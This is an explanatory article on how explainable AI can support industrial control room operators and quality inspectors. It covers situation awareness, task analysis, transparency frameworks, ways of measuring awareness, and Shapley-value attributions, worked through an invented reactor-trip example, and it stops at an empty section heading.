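# Explanations for Operators of Industrial AI: What Helps Situation Awareness and What Explanations Fail to Deliver

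## Operators, AI advice and situation awareness

Explanations for operators of industrial AI tell the person running a plant, power grid or production line why an AI system produced a particular output. The output may be a prediction that a pump will fail, a warning that a reading looks abnormal, advice to change a setting, or a judgment that a part is defective. These systems mostly serve as decision aids, leaving the decision to the operator. Research on explaining AI outputs is called explainable AI, or XAI. Where it concerns operators, it overlaps with human factors, an older field that has studied how people supervise machines since long before current AI.

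An operator here is the person who monitors and controls an industrial process or inspects its products. The engineer who builds the AI has a different job and needs different explanations.

### What operators and inspectors do

A control room operator keeps a process running within its limits. *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, 2021) describes this work in industries that turn raw materials into products such as chemicals, paper, metal or cement. Automation makes most of the adjustments. The operator monitors the process on several graphics screens, and the plant may supply several hundred signals. The operator has to notice when something drifts, find out why, and respond by lowering a feed rate, opening a valve, calling maintenance or shutting a unit down. Plants are highly autonomous while production is stable, but operators get very little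 support during start-ups, shutdowns and upsets, when they have the most to do.

A quality inspector checks parts on a line or at a bench for scratches, cracks, missing components or wrong dimensions, then passes each part, rejects it or sends it for rework. Each decision is quick, and most parts are good. A mistake either sends a defect to the customer or wastes a sound part. The inspector also has to think about the process, since the same scratch on ten parts in a row suggests a worn tool further up the line.

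### Where AI enters the work

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that monitor and control physical processes. Agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom took part. The guidance sorts uses of AI by the Purdue model, a common way of arranging a plant's devices and networks in levels, from the sensors up to the office.

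| Level | What sits there | Uses of AI in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and holding a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line, including the operator's screens | Detecting early signs of equipment anomalies and alerting the operator |
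| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, including stored process data | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations that support operators' decisions |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Workflow optimisation; analysis of plant and office data together |

Operators meet AI mainly at levels 2 and 3 of situation awareness. An anomaly detector learns how signals normally move together and flags departures, so the operator learns that something is unusual but not necessarily what. A fault or event predictor identifies a specific problem ahead, such as foaming in a vessel or a failed compressor. Other systems recommend an action. Kotriwala and colleagues name the operator as a user of all five applications they list: process monitoring, fault diagnosis, event prediction, predictive maintenance and soft sensors, which are models that estimate properties no instrument can measure directly or continuously.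 They drew the list of users partly from their own industrial projects, and most of them worked for ABB, which sells automation.

Quality inspectors usually encounter AI in image inspection. A camera photographs each part, a model trained on labelled pictures classifies it as good or defective, and the inspector confirms or overrules the result. The guidance has an entry called "quality control" at level 2, but it concerns equipment anomalies and doesn't cover image inspection.

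The guidance places large language models, the technology behind chatbots, typically at the business levels, but their use is already spreading to plant operations. In *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, Tan and Hoffmann (2026), also from ABB, describe support systems for process plants that use generative AI to answer operators' questions and recommend how to handle operating situations. They consider this work to be at an early stage.

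### Situation awareness

To judge any of these outputs the operator has to know what the process is doing. The standard account of that knowledge comes from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, whose 1988 definition the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts. Situation awareness has three levels, and a drum that separates liquid from gas can illustrate them:

- **Level 1, perception of what is happening.** The operator sees that the liquid in the drum has risen from 50% to 65% in ten minutes.
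- **Level 2, comprehension of what it means.** The outlet valve should have opened and has not, so the operator concludes that it has stuck.
- **Level 3, projection of what comes next.** At this rate the liquid will reach 95% in another twenty minutes and start to enter the gas line.

Endsley used "situation awareness" to mean a state of knowledge, as distinct from the process of reaching that state, in a passage quoted in Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness*. The distinction is useful to anyone buying or specifying explanations because an operator may read one carefully and still be wrong about the industrial process afterwards, so reading time does not measure awareness.

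Situation awareness matters as a means to better performance. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. These studies cover a variety of domains, including several military examples, and the total counts only positive findings, so it does not show how strong the link is in a control room.

### How supervision puts the operator out of touch

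Automation can weaken this knowledge. A person who adjusts a feed valve by hand sees how the process responds each time, which keeps their understanding of it current. Once a controller makes the adjustments, the person only watches. If the automation then fails, they are poorly prepared to take over, which human factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Kaber and Endsley (1997) described the problem in a process safety journal, in *Out-of-the-loop performance problems and the use of intermediate levels of automation*, and classed both supervisory control and passive monitoring as out-of-the-loop work.

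In an early experiment, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a kind of AI that applies rules written by people. After the system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. They considered several possible causes of the lost awareness, including lapses of vigilance, complacency and altered feedback, and judged the shift from active to passive information processing the most likely. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they kept.

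The navigation task differs from running a chemical plant, and the result is thirty years old and involved a much simpler machine, but later work supports the same conclusion. Endsley reviews that work in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) and names power grid operation and oil drilling as industries where similar failures contributed to major accidents. She also restates her "automation conundrum", which holds that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over when they must. This is her generalisation from the literature rather than a law measured in plants. If it holds, better AI alone will not solve the problem, because operators get used to not checking a system that has been right for months.

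Operators cannot inspect the rules of a machine-learning model, and the model may behave differently after an update, so the operator's mental model (their working idea of how the system behaves) goes out of date. Endsley also writes that people tend to anchor on a system's recommendation and then look for information with that recommendation already in mind.

Researchers have long discussed automating less as one remedy. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate divisions of work between person and computer in a dynamic control task, as a way to keep the operator involved. Explanations are a different remedy, meant to keep the operator informed without changing the division of work.

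### An example: a reactor about to trip

In an invented example, a chemical reaction gives off heat, and coolant flowing around the reactor carries it away. The temperature normally stays near 180 °C. A protection system trips the reactor (shuts it down automatically) at 200 °C. The thermometer now shows 188 °C, and the reading is rising by 1.5 °C a minute. An AI decision aid predicts a high-temperature trip in eight minutes and advises the operator to cut the feed.

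Two faults could explain this. The reactor may have lost coolant flow, in which case heat really is building up and cutting the feed is right, because it reduces the reaction and the heat it produces. Or the thermometer may be drifting upwards while the reactor is fine. Cutting the feed then loses production, disturbs a healthy process and leaves the faulty thermometer in service.

The two faults look the same on the temperature display, but the operator could tell them apart by checking a coolant flow meter or a second thermometer. At level 1, the operator needs to see the rising temperature and the coolant flow. At level 2, they need to know which fault they have, and at level 3, what the reactor will do over the next eight minutes with the feed on and with it off. The AI's message gives the operator part of level 3 but nothing about level 2, and the right decision depends on knowing which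 fault it is.

### Explanation and transparency, trust and reliance

Transparency is the display of an automated system's goals, reasoning, activity and expected results. Explanations are one part of it. For the reactor, a transparent display might continuously show which instruments the AI is using, its current prediction and the prediction's confidence level. An explanation would answer the narrower question of why the AI had just predicted a trip.

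The National Academies define display transparency as a real-time understanding of what the AI is doing, and explainability as a retrospective account of the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation. CISA and ASD's ACSC use explainability in much the same way, for individual decisions, but by transparency they mean openness about how the whole AI system was developed and how it operates. The difference matters when buying a system, because a vendor could meet the agencies' definition of transparency with extensive documentation that no operator ever sees on a screen.

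Over-trust is an attitude, the belief that the AI is more reliable than it is, while over-reliance is the behaviour of accepting AI advice that is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. In the reactor case, an operator over-relies by cutting the feed when a faulty thermometer has triggered the AI's warning, and under-relies by dismissing the warning when the coolant really has failed.

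Researchers usually measure over-trust through over-reliance, but either can occur without the other. An operator may doubt the AI but follow it anyway for lack of time to check. Another may trust it far too much but never come to harm because it happened to be right all shift. The literature does not always distinguish the two. For example, *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026), a survey of research on factory workers and adaptive systems, uses "overtrust" to mean blind acceptance itself.

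Overall accuracy can hide over-reliance. If an AI is right in 95 cases out of 100, an operator who accepts every recommendation also makes the right decision 95% of the time, despite accepting all five wrong recommendations. Any test of an explanation therefore has to report results separately for the cases where the AI was right and the cases where it was wrong.

Under-reliance is also a practical worry. Tan and Hoffmann write that plant operators and maintenance technicians will switch software off the first time it produces a false output they cannot explain. Five years earlier, Kotriwala and colleagues reported that operators were known to lose confidence in model-predictive control, an established form of automatic control, and deactivate it. Both reports are observations, not measurements, and come from people who supply such systems and have an interest in keeping them switched on.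 This may be why winning the operator's trust comes up so often in industrial writing on XAI.

### What the operator needs and what the engineer needs

The engineer who builds a model wants to know whether it works for the right reasons. An explanation can reveal that the model has learned a quirk of the training data, and the engineer then has days or weeks to repair the model. Operators, who cannot repair the model and usually do not want to, need to know whether a particular output is correct and what to do about it.

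Kotriwala and colleagues distinguish users by available time and expertise, which differ even among people in the same plant. Process and automation engineers have a strong theoretical background and tend to deal with slower problems of quality or efficiency. Operators must respond quickly, and their expertise often comes from individual experience of that particular plant. The researchers conclude that operators mostly need explanations of single predictions, which should let them check the output and choose an action. They offered these points in 2021 as theses that still required empirical validation.

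More recent surveys suggest that explanation tools still do not meet operators' needs. Pereira and colleagues say that the standard XAI methods, which score how much each input contributed to an output, make sense to data scientists but seldom give factory operators anything to act on. Their example is a system that estimates workers' fatigue from wearable sensors. Its explanation lists the angular velocity of a chest sensor and the maximum heart rate as leading predictors, but an instruction to lower the bench would help a worker more. Endsley similarly argued in 2023 that XAI methods had often been more useful to developers than to end users.

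### What people expect explanations to do

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend explainable AI for several reasons. When staff cannot see how a model reaches its decisions, they find it hard to audit the model or to diagnose and correct its errors. This makes troubleshooting harder, lengthens recovery times, lowers availability and creates risks to functional safety. Regulators may want an audit trail. The agencies also expect clear documentation of the AI's decision-making to help people understand and validate its outputs. Most of these reasons concern engineers and auditors who work after the event, and only the last is of much relevance to an operator who has eight minutes to respond.

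The same guidance warns that people may come to depend on AI, miss critical information whenever the AI misses it, and lose the skill to run equipment by hand. It also warns that false alarms from AI distract operators and add to their cognitive load, which would be worst during an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than anyone can assess them. The agencies leave open whether current XAI techniques are adequate for operational technology and advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. Their references include no experiment with operators, so the recommendation rests on the agencies' judgement.

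It rests on two testable expectations. The first is that explanations improve situation awareness. In the reactor case, operators who receive an explanation should more often know whether they have lost coolant or have a faulty thermometer, and what will happen next. The second is that explanations help operators reject wrong advice. If the thermometer is at fault, more operators should leave the feed alone when they receive an explanation.

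Whether an explanation helps operators understand the AI and whether it helps them make better decisions are separate questions. An operator could reject wrong advice after checking a second thermometer, with no explanation from the AI. An explanation could also teach the operator more about the model while making its wrong advice more convincing. The National Academies report that explanations can raise trust at the risk of over-reliance, even when they give the recipient no meaningful new information.

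## Working out what the operator needs to know, and testing whether they know it

Testing whether an explanation improves situation awareness requires deciding what the operator needs to know and then checking whether they know it. Human factors researchers had methods for both long before current AI, and explainable AI researchers have borrowed them.

### Goal-directed task analysis

Analysts usually work out what an operator needs to know through goal-directed task analysis (GDTA). Endsley's *Determining SA Requirements* describes it as a form of cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for studying the thinking behind a job. The analyst lists the operator's goals, the decisions under each goal, and the information each decision requires. Haffaci (2021), writing about ship pilots, contrasts this with ordinary task analysis, which studies what the pilot does. GDTA identifies what the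 pilot is trying to achieve and what they must know to do so, at all three levels of awareness.

In a control room the two can give quite different lists. An ordinary task analysis of the reactor operator would record that they watch the temperature trend, acknowledge the alarm and open the feed screen. These actions reflect the present equipment, including its gaps. If the plant never put the second thermometer on the overview screen, operators may rarely look at it, and it won't appear in the analysis.

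*Protocols for CTA*, a handbook of cognitive task analysis whose references run to 2005, sets out GDTA in eight steps:

1. Read job descriptions, manuals and performance standards, enough to follow the operators' vocabulary but without deciding in advance what their goals are.
2. Interview experienced operators, preferably one at a time and for no more than two hours, starting with the overall goals of the job. Two interviewers save time, because one can go through the notes while the other asks questions.
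3. Sort the notes into a first hierarchy of goals and subgoals, and expect it to change.
4. Under each goal, write down the decisions and the information each one needs. Manuals can fill gaps, but they describe current procedures, which operators often don't follow to the letter.
5. Take the draft back to operators one part at a time. Ask what else they would need to know, and how each piece of data helps them.
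6. Revise the draft, merging goals that turn out to be the same but keeping all their information requirements.
7. Repeat the interviews and revisions until the analysis is comprehensive.
8. Have a larger group of operators check it, and watch people doing the job, live or in a simulator. If they look for something that is not in the analysis, find out why.

The question in step 5 about how data helps brings out the higher levels. An operator who mentions watching the coolant flow has named a level 1 need. When the interviewer asks how the flow helps, they might answer that they use it to distinguish a real loss of cooling from a bad thermometer, which is a level 2 need. The handbook advises analysts not to worry much about which level an item belongs to. The levels are mainly there to make analysts think about how people use the information.

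It also says to keep an item that only some experts mention, since the others may never have faced the situation where it is needed. In a process plant, this applies especially to rare upsets, which even a good operator can go years without seeing.

The method is slow. According to the handbook, many jobs need 3 to 10 interview sessions, and the result depends on the judgement of both the analyst and the experts. Operators can also go beyond reviewing a list and help design the display, which is known as participatory design. The form of the questions matters in both approaches. In its advice on checking models of expert reasoning, the handbook says that questions about a particular case ("how did you reason that night?") work better than questions about what people typically do, and that experts may agree with a ready-made model to please the interviewer.

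Operators' logs can supplement interviews. At the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California, operators tune a particle accelerator by adjusting 27 parameters to make its X-ray pulses as intense as possible. Rahman, Mishra and Hu (2025), in *Reversing the Lens*, searched about 350,000 log entries from 2009 to 2022 for parameters that operators mentioned together. Novices with less than a year's experience, people with one to four years and experts with more than four all divided the parameters into nearly the same three groups: beam transport and steering, beam energy and compression, and everything else. Within these groups, the links between parameters were looser and more varied among novices.

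A display designer could reasonably arrange the readings in those groups, since even new staff seem to think of them that way. But the logs record what operators wrote down together, not what they needed to know before choosing a setting, and the study didn't test any displays.

### The reactor example as a list of needs

For the reactor, the overall goal is to keep production going without letting the temperature reach the 200 °C trip. An analysis of the eight minutes after the AI's warning might look like this:

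| Decision | Level 1: what is happening | Level 2: what it means | Level 3: what comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reactor really overheating? | Main thermometer and its rate of rise; second thermometer; coolant flow | Whether the plant has lost coolant or the thermometer is drifting | Whether the true temperature will go on rising |
| Should the feed be cut? | Present feed rate; true temperature | Whether the reaction makes more heat than the coolant can remove | Temperature over the next eight minutes with the feed on and with it off |
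| Is the AI's warning sound? | The prediction, and which instruments went into it | Whether the prediction depends on the suspect thermometer | Whether the AI would still predict a trip if that reading were false |

Operators face the decisions in the top two rows whether or not the plant has a decision aid, while those in the bottom row arise only with the AI. This distinction helps in specifying what the operator needs, because instruments supply most of the information for the top two rows and only the bottom row calls for an explanation in the strict sense. Showing the coolant flow and the second thermometer next to the AI's warning might help the operator more than any account of the AI's reasoning.

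The same exercise shows that a quality inspector needs to know about the run of recent parts as well as the current one, because the inspector may have to stop the line. A system that explains its verdict on one part at a time does not meet that need, however good each explanation is.

### How much of the AI belongs on the list

A designer might decide that operators need to know nothing about the AI. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, written for a US nuclear power research programme, describe a case where that works and one where it failed. Electronic stability control in a car corrects a loss of grip without telling the driver, and they see little reason to show the driver how it works. In the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight control function called MCAS pushed the nose down, without telling the pilots, when a sensor indicated that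 the aircraft was climbing too steeply. In two fatal accidents the sensor had malfunctioned. The crew manual and the training for the new model left out MCAS, and the pilots had no way to infer what it was doing.

That case involved airline pilots, but it resembles the reactor with a drifting thermometer. Boeing had assumed that MCAS would never require human intervention. On that assumption, no pilot decision depended on MCAS, so nothing about it belonged on the list of what pilots needed to know. An analyst can guard against this omission by asking, for each input to the AI, what the operator would have to decide if that input were wrong.

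Showing everything is no better, as Skraaning and colleagues expect it would almost certainly overload operators. They distinguish full comprehension, in which operators understand the automation's inner workings, from attainable comprehension, in which operators get a simplified rationale for the decisions of a system too opaque to understand completely. They suggest that attainable comprehension may be the kind to develop for future nuclear plants. It is probably the only realistic aim for most machine-learning models in a control room. A list of decisions gives some basis for choosing what to leave out.

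### SAFE-AI and SAT

Two frameworks turn needs like these into content for a display. Chen and colleagues published the older one, the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, in 2014 for people working with military robots and software agents. It specifies what the agent should share. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) starts instead from the person's needs. It recommends doing a GDTA or a similar analysis, picking out the needs that concern the AI, and choosing explanation methods to meet them.

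The table follows Sanneman and Shah's account of both frameworks, and its last column applies them to the reactor.

| Level | SAT | SAFE-AI | Reactor decision aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's goals, actions and plans | What the AI did or is doing, including its inputs and outputs | Trip predicted in eight minutes, from the main thermometer and the feed rate |
| 2 | The agent's reasoning, including the constraints on it | Why the AI did it, and how that relates to its goals | The thermometer's rate of rise contributed most to the prediction |
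| 3 | Predicted outcomes, consequences of actions, uncertainty | What the AI will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, or what would change its output | With a steady thermometer reading, the AI would predict no trip |

Sanneman and Shah put goals at level 2, because an agent's goals help explain its current actions, and they add counterfactuals to level 3. They divide level 3 into two kinds of reasoning. In forward simulation, the operator imagines changing an input, such as halving the coolant flow, and works out what the AI would do. In backward reasoning, the operator starts from an outcome, such as "no trip", and works out which inputs would produce it.

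They place much existing explainable AI at level 2, including methods that score how much each input mattered. They point out that someone who knows why the AI produced one output may still be unable to predict the next. They also warn against supplying information just because it is available, since irrelevant or excessive detail can confuse people and add to their workload.

Sanneman and Shah say that SAFE-AI covers only the part of situation awareness that concerns the AI. In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley separates awareness of the task, of the AI agent and of the teamwork between person and AI, and holds that people need all three. A buyer can easily confuse awareness of the AI with awareness of the task because both use the same level numbers. Level 3 in SAFE-AI means predicting what the AI will do, while the operator's level 3 means predicting what the reactor will do. A person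 could predict the AI's next output perfectly without knowing whether the reactor will reach 200 °C. When a supplier offers "level 3 explanations", the buyer should ask whether they help the operator predict the AI or the reactor.

SAFE-AI is a proposal that Sanneman and Shah illustrate with a hypothetical planetary rover. It helps to organise requirements, but following it does not make an explanation useful. SAT has been tested in experiments, but their quality is disputed.

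### The criticism of SAT

Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2020, when the SAT model had dominated human factors writing on transparency for more than five years. They concluded that it was too early to say either that displays actually expressed the model (verification) or that the model correctly predicted how people would perform (validation).

The displays differed in what they showed at each level, even among researchers at the laboratory that developed SAT. Some displays also showed content that belonged to one level at another, or at more than one. Skraaning and colleagues add that another 2020 review had independently noticed the same thing. If one team shows uncertainty at level 2 and another at level 3, a designer who reads that "level 3" helped in an experiment won't know which information to copy.

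The results were also patchy. Task performance only sometimes improved as the displays added levels, and effects on workload were mostly weak. Skraaning and colleagues tabulated five experimental papers for situation awareness, which the model is named after. Three reported no observations of it, one found small effects for some of the predictions, and one found no effect. They thought the evidence on performance and trust was stronger, though still "fickle", and wanted experiments to include a baseline condition. All the applications they found were military decision aids, so none of this evidence came from a process plant.

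Sanneman and Shah took a more favourable view two years later. They cite experiments that Chen and colleagues published between 2016 and 2018, in which people who saw more transparent displays answered questions about comprehension and prediction better. Both assessments draw on the same 2018 summary paper, so the disagreement seems to be about how much weight to give small, uneven effects. Given the evidence that Skraaning and colleagues set out, anyone buying a system would be safer sharing their caution.

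SAT's levels can still serve as a checklist, but the inconsistency makes "complies with SAT" a poor contract requirement. A specification that lists the items themselves (the coolant flow beside the warning, the forecast with the feed off, the confidence in that forecast) leaves much less room for interpretation.

### Freezing the simulator and asking questions

The list of needs also supplies the questions for a test. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley proposed in 1988, operators run a realistic scenario in a simulator. At moments they cannot anticipate, the tester freezes the scenario, blanks the screens and asks about the state of the process. The simulator holds the true values, so the tester can mark every answer right or wrong. For the reactor, the questions might include:

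- Level 1: Is the coolant flow normal, low or zero?
- Level 2: What is causing the temperature reading to rise: loss of coolant, a faulty thermometer, or a change in the feed?
- Level 3: If nobody touches the feed, will the reactor's true temperature in five minutes be below 190 °C, between 190 and 200 °C, or above 200 °C?

Sanneman and Shah propose a similar test with questions about the AI, such as which instruments it used or whether it would still predict a trip without the main thermometer. A test of an explanation for operators needs both these questions and the ones about the reactor, because an operator who does well only on the AI questions has learned about the software but not the plant.

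*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon, Cucurachi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 systematic reviews that together covered more than 477 studies and 38 measurement tools, and calls SAGAT the current gold standard. Across 152 studies, SAGAT detected the predicted difference in awareness 85.5% of the time, and 94% of the time in the 64 studies that followed the prescribed procedure. Scores did not depend on working memory, which addresses the worry that blanking the screens makes SAGAT a memory test.

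These figures may be a little too favourable. All the evidence for SAGAT's validity in the meta-review comes from reviews by Endsley, who devised the technique, although the studies in them had many different authors. Other researchers have criticised one of her reviews for selecting significant results in a way that can overestimate how well awareness predicts performance. Published studies may also use better questions than a plant's own test would. The Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI), a variant meant for control rooms, detected the expected difference in 75% of cases, but this result comes from only four studies.

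SAGAT has no standard set of questions, so the quality of the questions matters a great deal. Moens and colleagues say that guidance on turning a GDTA into good questions remains largely conceptual and leaves ambiguities. They recommend that researchers always publish the questions they used. A buyer can also ask a supplier for the questions it used.

They also recommend keeping to the published procedure. In outline, operators get three to five practice runs. The tester leaves the first three minutes undisturbed, then freezes the scenario at least two or three times, at random moments three to six minutes apart. Each freeze lasts at most two minutes and includes roughly 10 to 15 questions covering all three levels. An eight-minute upset has room for at most two freezes, so the reactor scenario would have to begin well before the temperature starts to climb.

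It is less clear whether the freezes disturb what they measure. None of the 11 studies that looked for harm to performance or workload found any, but a question can act as a cue. An operator who has just answered a question about the coolant flow may check it as soon as the screens come back. Mixing in questions about unrelated parts of the process makes the hint less obvious. Testers can't freeze a running plant, so the alternative there is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). The tester asks one question at a time while the work and the displays continue, and records how quickly and accurately the operator answers. SPAM detected the expected differences in only 64% of cases, and 6 of 15 studies found that it harmed performance or raised workload. Operators may also put off answering until they are less busy, so SPAM can miss the most important moments.

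Researchers have adapted SAGAT to test explanations, mostly with people who are not industrial operators. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) used three questions per level, each with two to four possible answers. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* describes an online study in which 100 people answered questions about frozen replays of real drives. Replays are cheap and show real rather than simulated conditions. But viewers cannot control what happens, so researchers cannot tell from such a test whether better awareness would have changed what they did.

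### Self-ratings and other measures

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) takes far less work and costs almost nothing. Operators rate their own awareness on a scale after the scenario, so it needs no freezes or task-specific questions.

Most studies that compared SART with objective questions found no significant correlation between them. Moens and colleagues report the explanation that self-ratings reflect people's confidence and workload more than their knowledge. People who got through the scenario well also tend to rate their awareness highly, even if they were lucky. In the reactor example, an operator who correctly followed the AI's advice to cut the feed may give themselves the top rating without having known that the coolant had failed.

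This is a serious weakness when evaluating explanations, because a fluent explanation could make operators feel better informed whether or not they are, and SART would record the feeling as an improvement. SART is best used alongside SAGAT. If SART scores rise and SAGAT scores stay flat, the explanation has made operators more confident without improving their knowledge of the process.

Eye tracking records where people look, and researchers have used it with nuclear control room operators. It covers level 1 at most, since an operator can look at the coolant flow without understanding it. Workload also affects the readings. Observer ratings, in which an expert watches and scores the operator, come mainly from health care and capture behaviour, such as communication, better than they capture knowledge.

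Task performance doesn't work as a measure of situation awareness, because people can act correctly without understanding the situation, or understand it and still act wrongly. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies from 2000 to 2024, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. A test should therefore record both what operators knew and what they did, including whether they accepted wrong advice.

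### Reading the results

Suppose a plant tests an explanation for the reactor's decision aid. One group of 20 operators sees the AI's warning alone, and another group of 20 sees the warning with the explanation. The simulator freezes three times, with four questions per level each time, which gives 240 answers per level in each group. These are the invented results:

| Level | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Difference |
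|---|---|---|---|
| 1, perception | 80% | 78% | −2 points |
| 2, comprehension | 60% | 75% | +15 points |
| 3, projection | 45% | 45% | 0 |

More operators understood what was wrong (level 2), but they were no better at predicting what would happen next (level 3). The average over all three levels would rise from about 62% to 66%, which would look like a slight general benefit. Moens and colleagues advise against combining levels because the average would hide the large gain at level 2 and the lack of any gain at level 3.

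Some of the differences could be chance. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference at level 2 would be √(0.60 × 0.40/240 + 0.75 × 0.25/240), or about 4 points, and the 15-point gain is more than three times that. The standard error at level 1 is also about 4 points, so chance could easily explain the 2-point drop. At level 3 the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9 points worse to 9 points better, which rules out a large improvement in projection but not a modest one. The true uncertainty is larger because each operator gave twelve answers, which are not independent of each other.

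How to interpret the 45% at level 3 also depends on how many answers the operators had to choose from. Guessing would get 50% right with two options, 33% with three and 25% with four. If there were two options, these operators did no better than chance, and the plant had this problem before anyone considered adding an explanation. They may know that the coolant has failed and still misjudge whether they have two minutes or ten. More detail about the AI's reasons is unlikely to fix that. A forecast of the temperature with the feed on and with it off addresses the problem directly, and the plant could test that next.

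The plant also has to split the gain at level 2 by whether the AI was right. Suppose half the scenarios had a real loss of coolant and half had a drifting thermometer, and operators without the explanation identified the fault 60% of the time in both. With the explanation, they might identify the loss of coolant 95% of the time and the drifting thermometer 55% of the time. The average would still be 75%, but the whole gain would come from cases where the AI was right, and operators would be slightly worse at spotting the faulty thermometer than without the explanation.

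## Explanations that show which readings drove the AI's output

A supplier could explain the reactor's warning by listing the readings behind it and scoring how much each one contributed. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) describes this method, called attribution, as the most widely used approach in industrial fault diagnosis.

Two studies with industrial workers had different results. Control room operators in copper and pulp plants often misread the scores, while inspectors in an electronics factory made far fewer mistakes when the AI marked the suspect part of the picture. This is partly because of how the scores are calculated.

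### Shapley values

The best-known way to calculate the scores is SHAP, a method based on game theory. It applies a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among members who contributed unequally. SHAP treats the readings as the team members and the AI's output as the winnings.

Suppose the reactor's decision aid estimates the risk of a trip at 10%, its average prediction for the plant, when it has neither the coolant flow nor the temperature. Its estimate is 40% with only the coolant flow, which is low, 30% with only the temperature, and 70% with both. Together, the two readings raise the estimate by 60 percentage points, and the explanation has to divide those points between them.

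The answer depends on which reading comes first, so Shapley's rule tries every order and takes the average:

| Order in which the readings arrive | Points for coolant flow | Points for temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, then temperature | 40 − 10 = 30 | 70 − 40 = 30 |
| Temperature, then flow | 70 − 30 = 40 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Average | **35** | **25** |

The display would credit coolant flow with 35 points and temperature with 25. Added to the starting 10%, they give the 70% on the screen. For n readings, the credit for reading i is

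φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other readings, |S| is the number of readings in the set, and v(S) is the AI's output when it has only those readings. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the readings in S arrive before i.

Most models can't run with a reading missing, so the software usually fills the gap with values from past data and averages the resulting predictions. The scores therefore depend on which past data it uses. If the data come from steady running, a start-up temperature looks unusual. If they come from earlier start-ups, the same temperature may score close to zero. Computing time also limits how exact the scores can be. Two readings make four combinations and thirty make more than a billion, so for a plant with several hundred signals the software has to estimate the scores from a sample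 of them.

A score of 35 for coolant flow means that the flow reading moved the AI's prediction by 35 points. The score doesn't show how much of the reactor's trouble low flow caused, or whether the flow meter is right. The temperature reading gets 25 points even if the coolant really has failed and the high temperature is a symptom of that failure.

The scores could still help with the diagnosis. If the thermometer were drifting and the coolant were fine, the flow would get a small score, or a negative one for lowering the risk, and the temperature would account for nearly all of the warning. An operator who noticed this would have reason to suspect the thermometer.

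### What a second thermometer does to the scores

Now suppose the plant connects a second thermometer, B, to the AI. B always gives the same reading as the first thermometer, A, and the retrained model makes the same predictions as before whether it uses A, B or both. The reactor is unchanged and the risk is still 70%.

There are now six possible orders. The later of the two thermometers adds nothing, because the AI already has the temperature. Thermometer A adds 30 points in one order (flow, A, B), 20 points in the two orders where it comes first, and nothing in the other three, for an average of 11.7 points. Thermometer B has the same average. Coolant flow adds 30 points in the two orders where it comes first and 40 in the other four.

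| Reading | One thermometer | Two thermometers |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant flow | 35 | 36.7 |
| Thermometer A | 25 | 11.7 |
| Thermometer B | not connected | 11.7 |

Thermometer A has lost more than half its credit. On a ranked list it could drop below a minor reading with 15 points, and an operator might conclude that temperature hardly matters to this prediction. A different training run could produce a model that does not use B at all. A would then keep its 25 points and B would get none, although both instruments are equally good.

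Process plants have many readings that move together, partly because engineers install spare instruments. The practical remedy is to treat such readings as one input. If the software scores "reactor temperature" as a group, the group regains its 25 points. A specification should say which instruments belong together, and the list has to come from people who know the plant.

### Attention weights and heatmaps

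Some models produce their own scores as they run. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots and some forecasting systems, calculates attention weights, which set how much each part of the input feeds into the next step. In a forecast, each part might be one of the past 24 hours, and a dashboard can shade the hours with the largest weights.

These weights are easy to display but harder to interpret than Shapley values. They always add up to 100%, so some hours look important even on a day when nothing happened. They have no plus or minus sign, so the operator can't tell whether an hour pushed the forecast up or down. Later steps in the network may also amplify or cancel what a heavily weighted hour contributed.

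For images, attribution usually takes the form of a heatmap, a coloured layer over the picture that marks the areas with the most influence on the output. One simple way to make a heatmap is to cover part of the picture with a grey square, measure how much the output changes, and repeat for every other part. Methods based on class activation mapping instead use the activity inside the network. *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a map shows how important each region is for the model's prediction of one chosen class, such as "battery missing".

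One illustration, a mock-up rather than a test, shows a circuit board with a missing battery. In one version, the heatmap highlights the empty battery holder. In another, it highlights a loose battery beside the board, because the model has learned that a battery on the bench means the board has none. The output is correct in both versions, but the second model would fail once someone cleared the loose battery off the bench.

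### Copper and pulp operators

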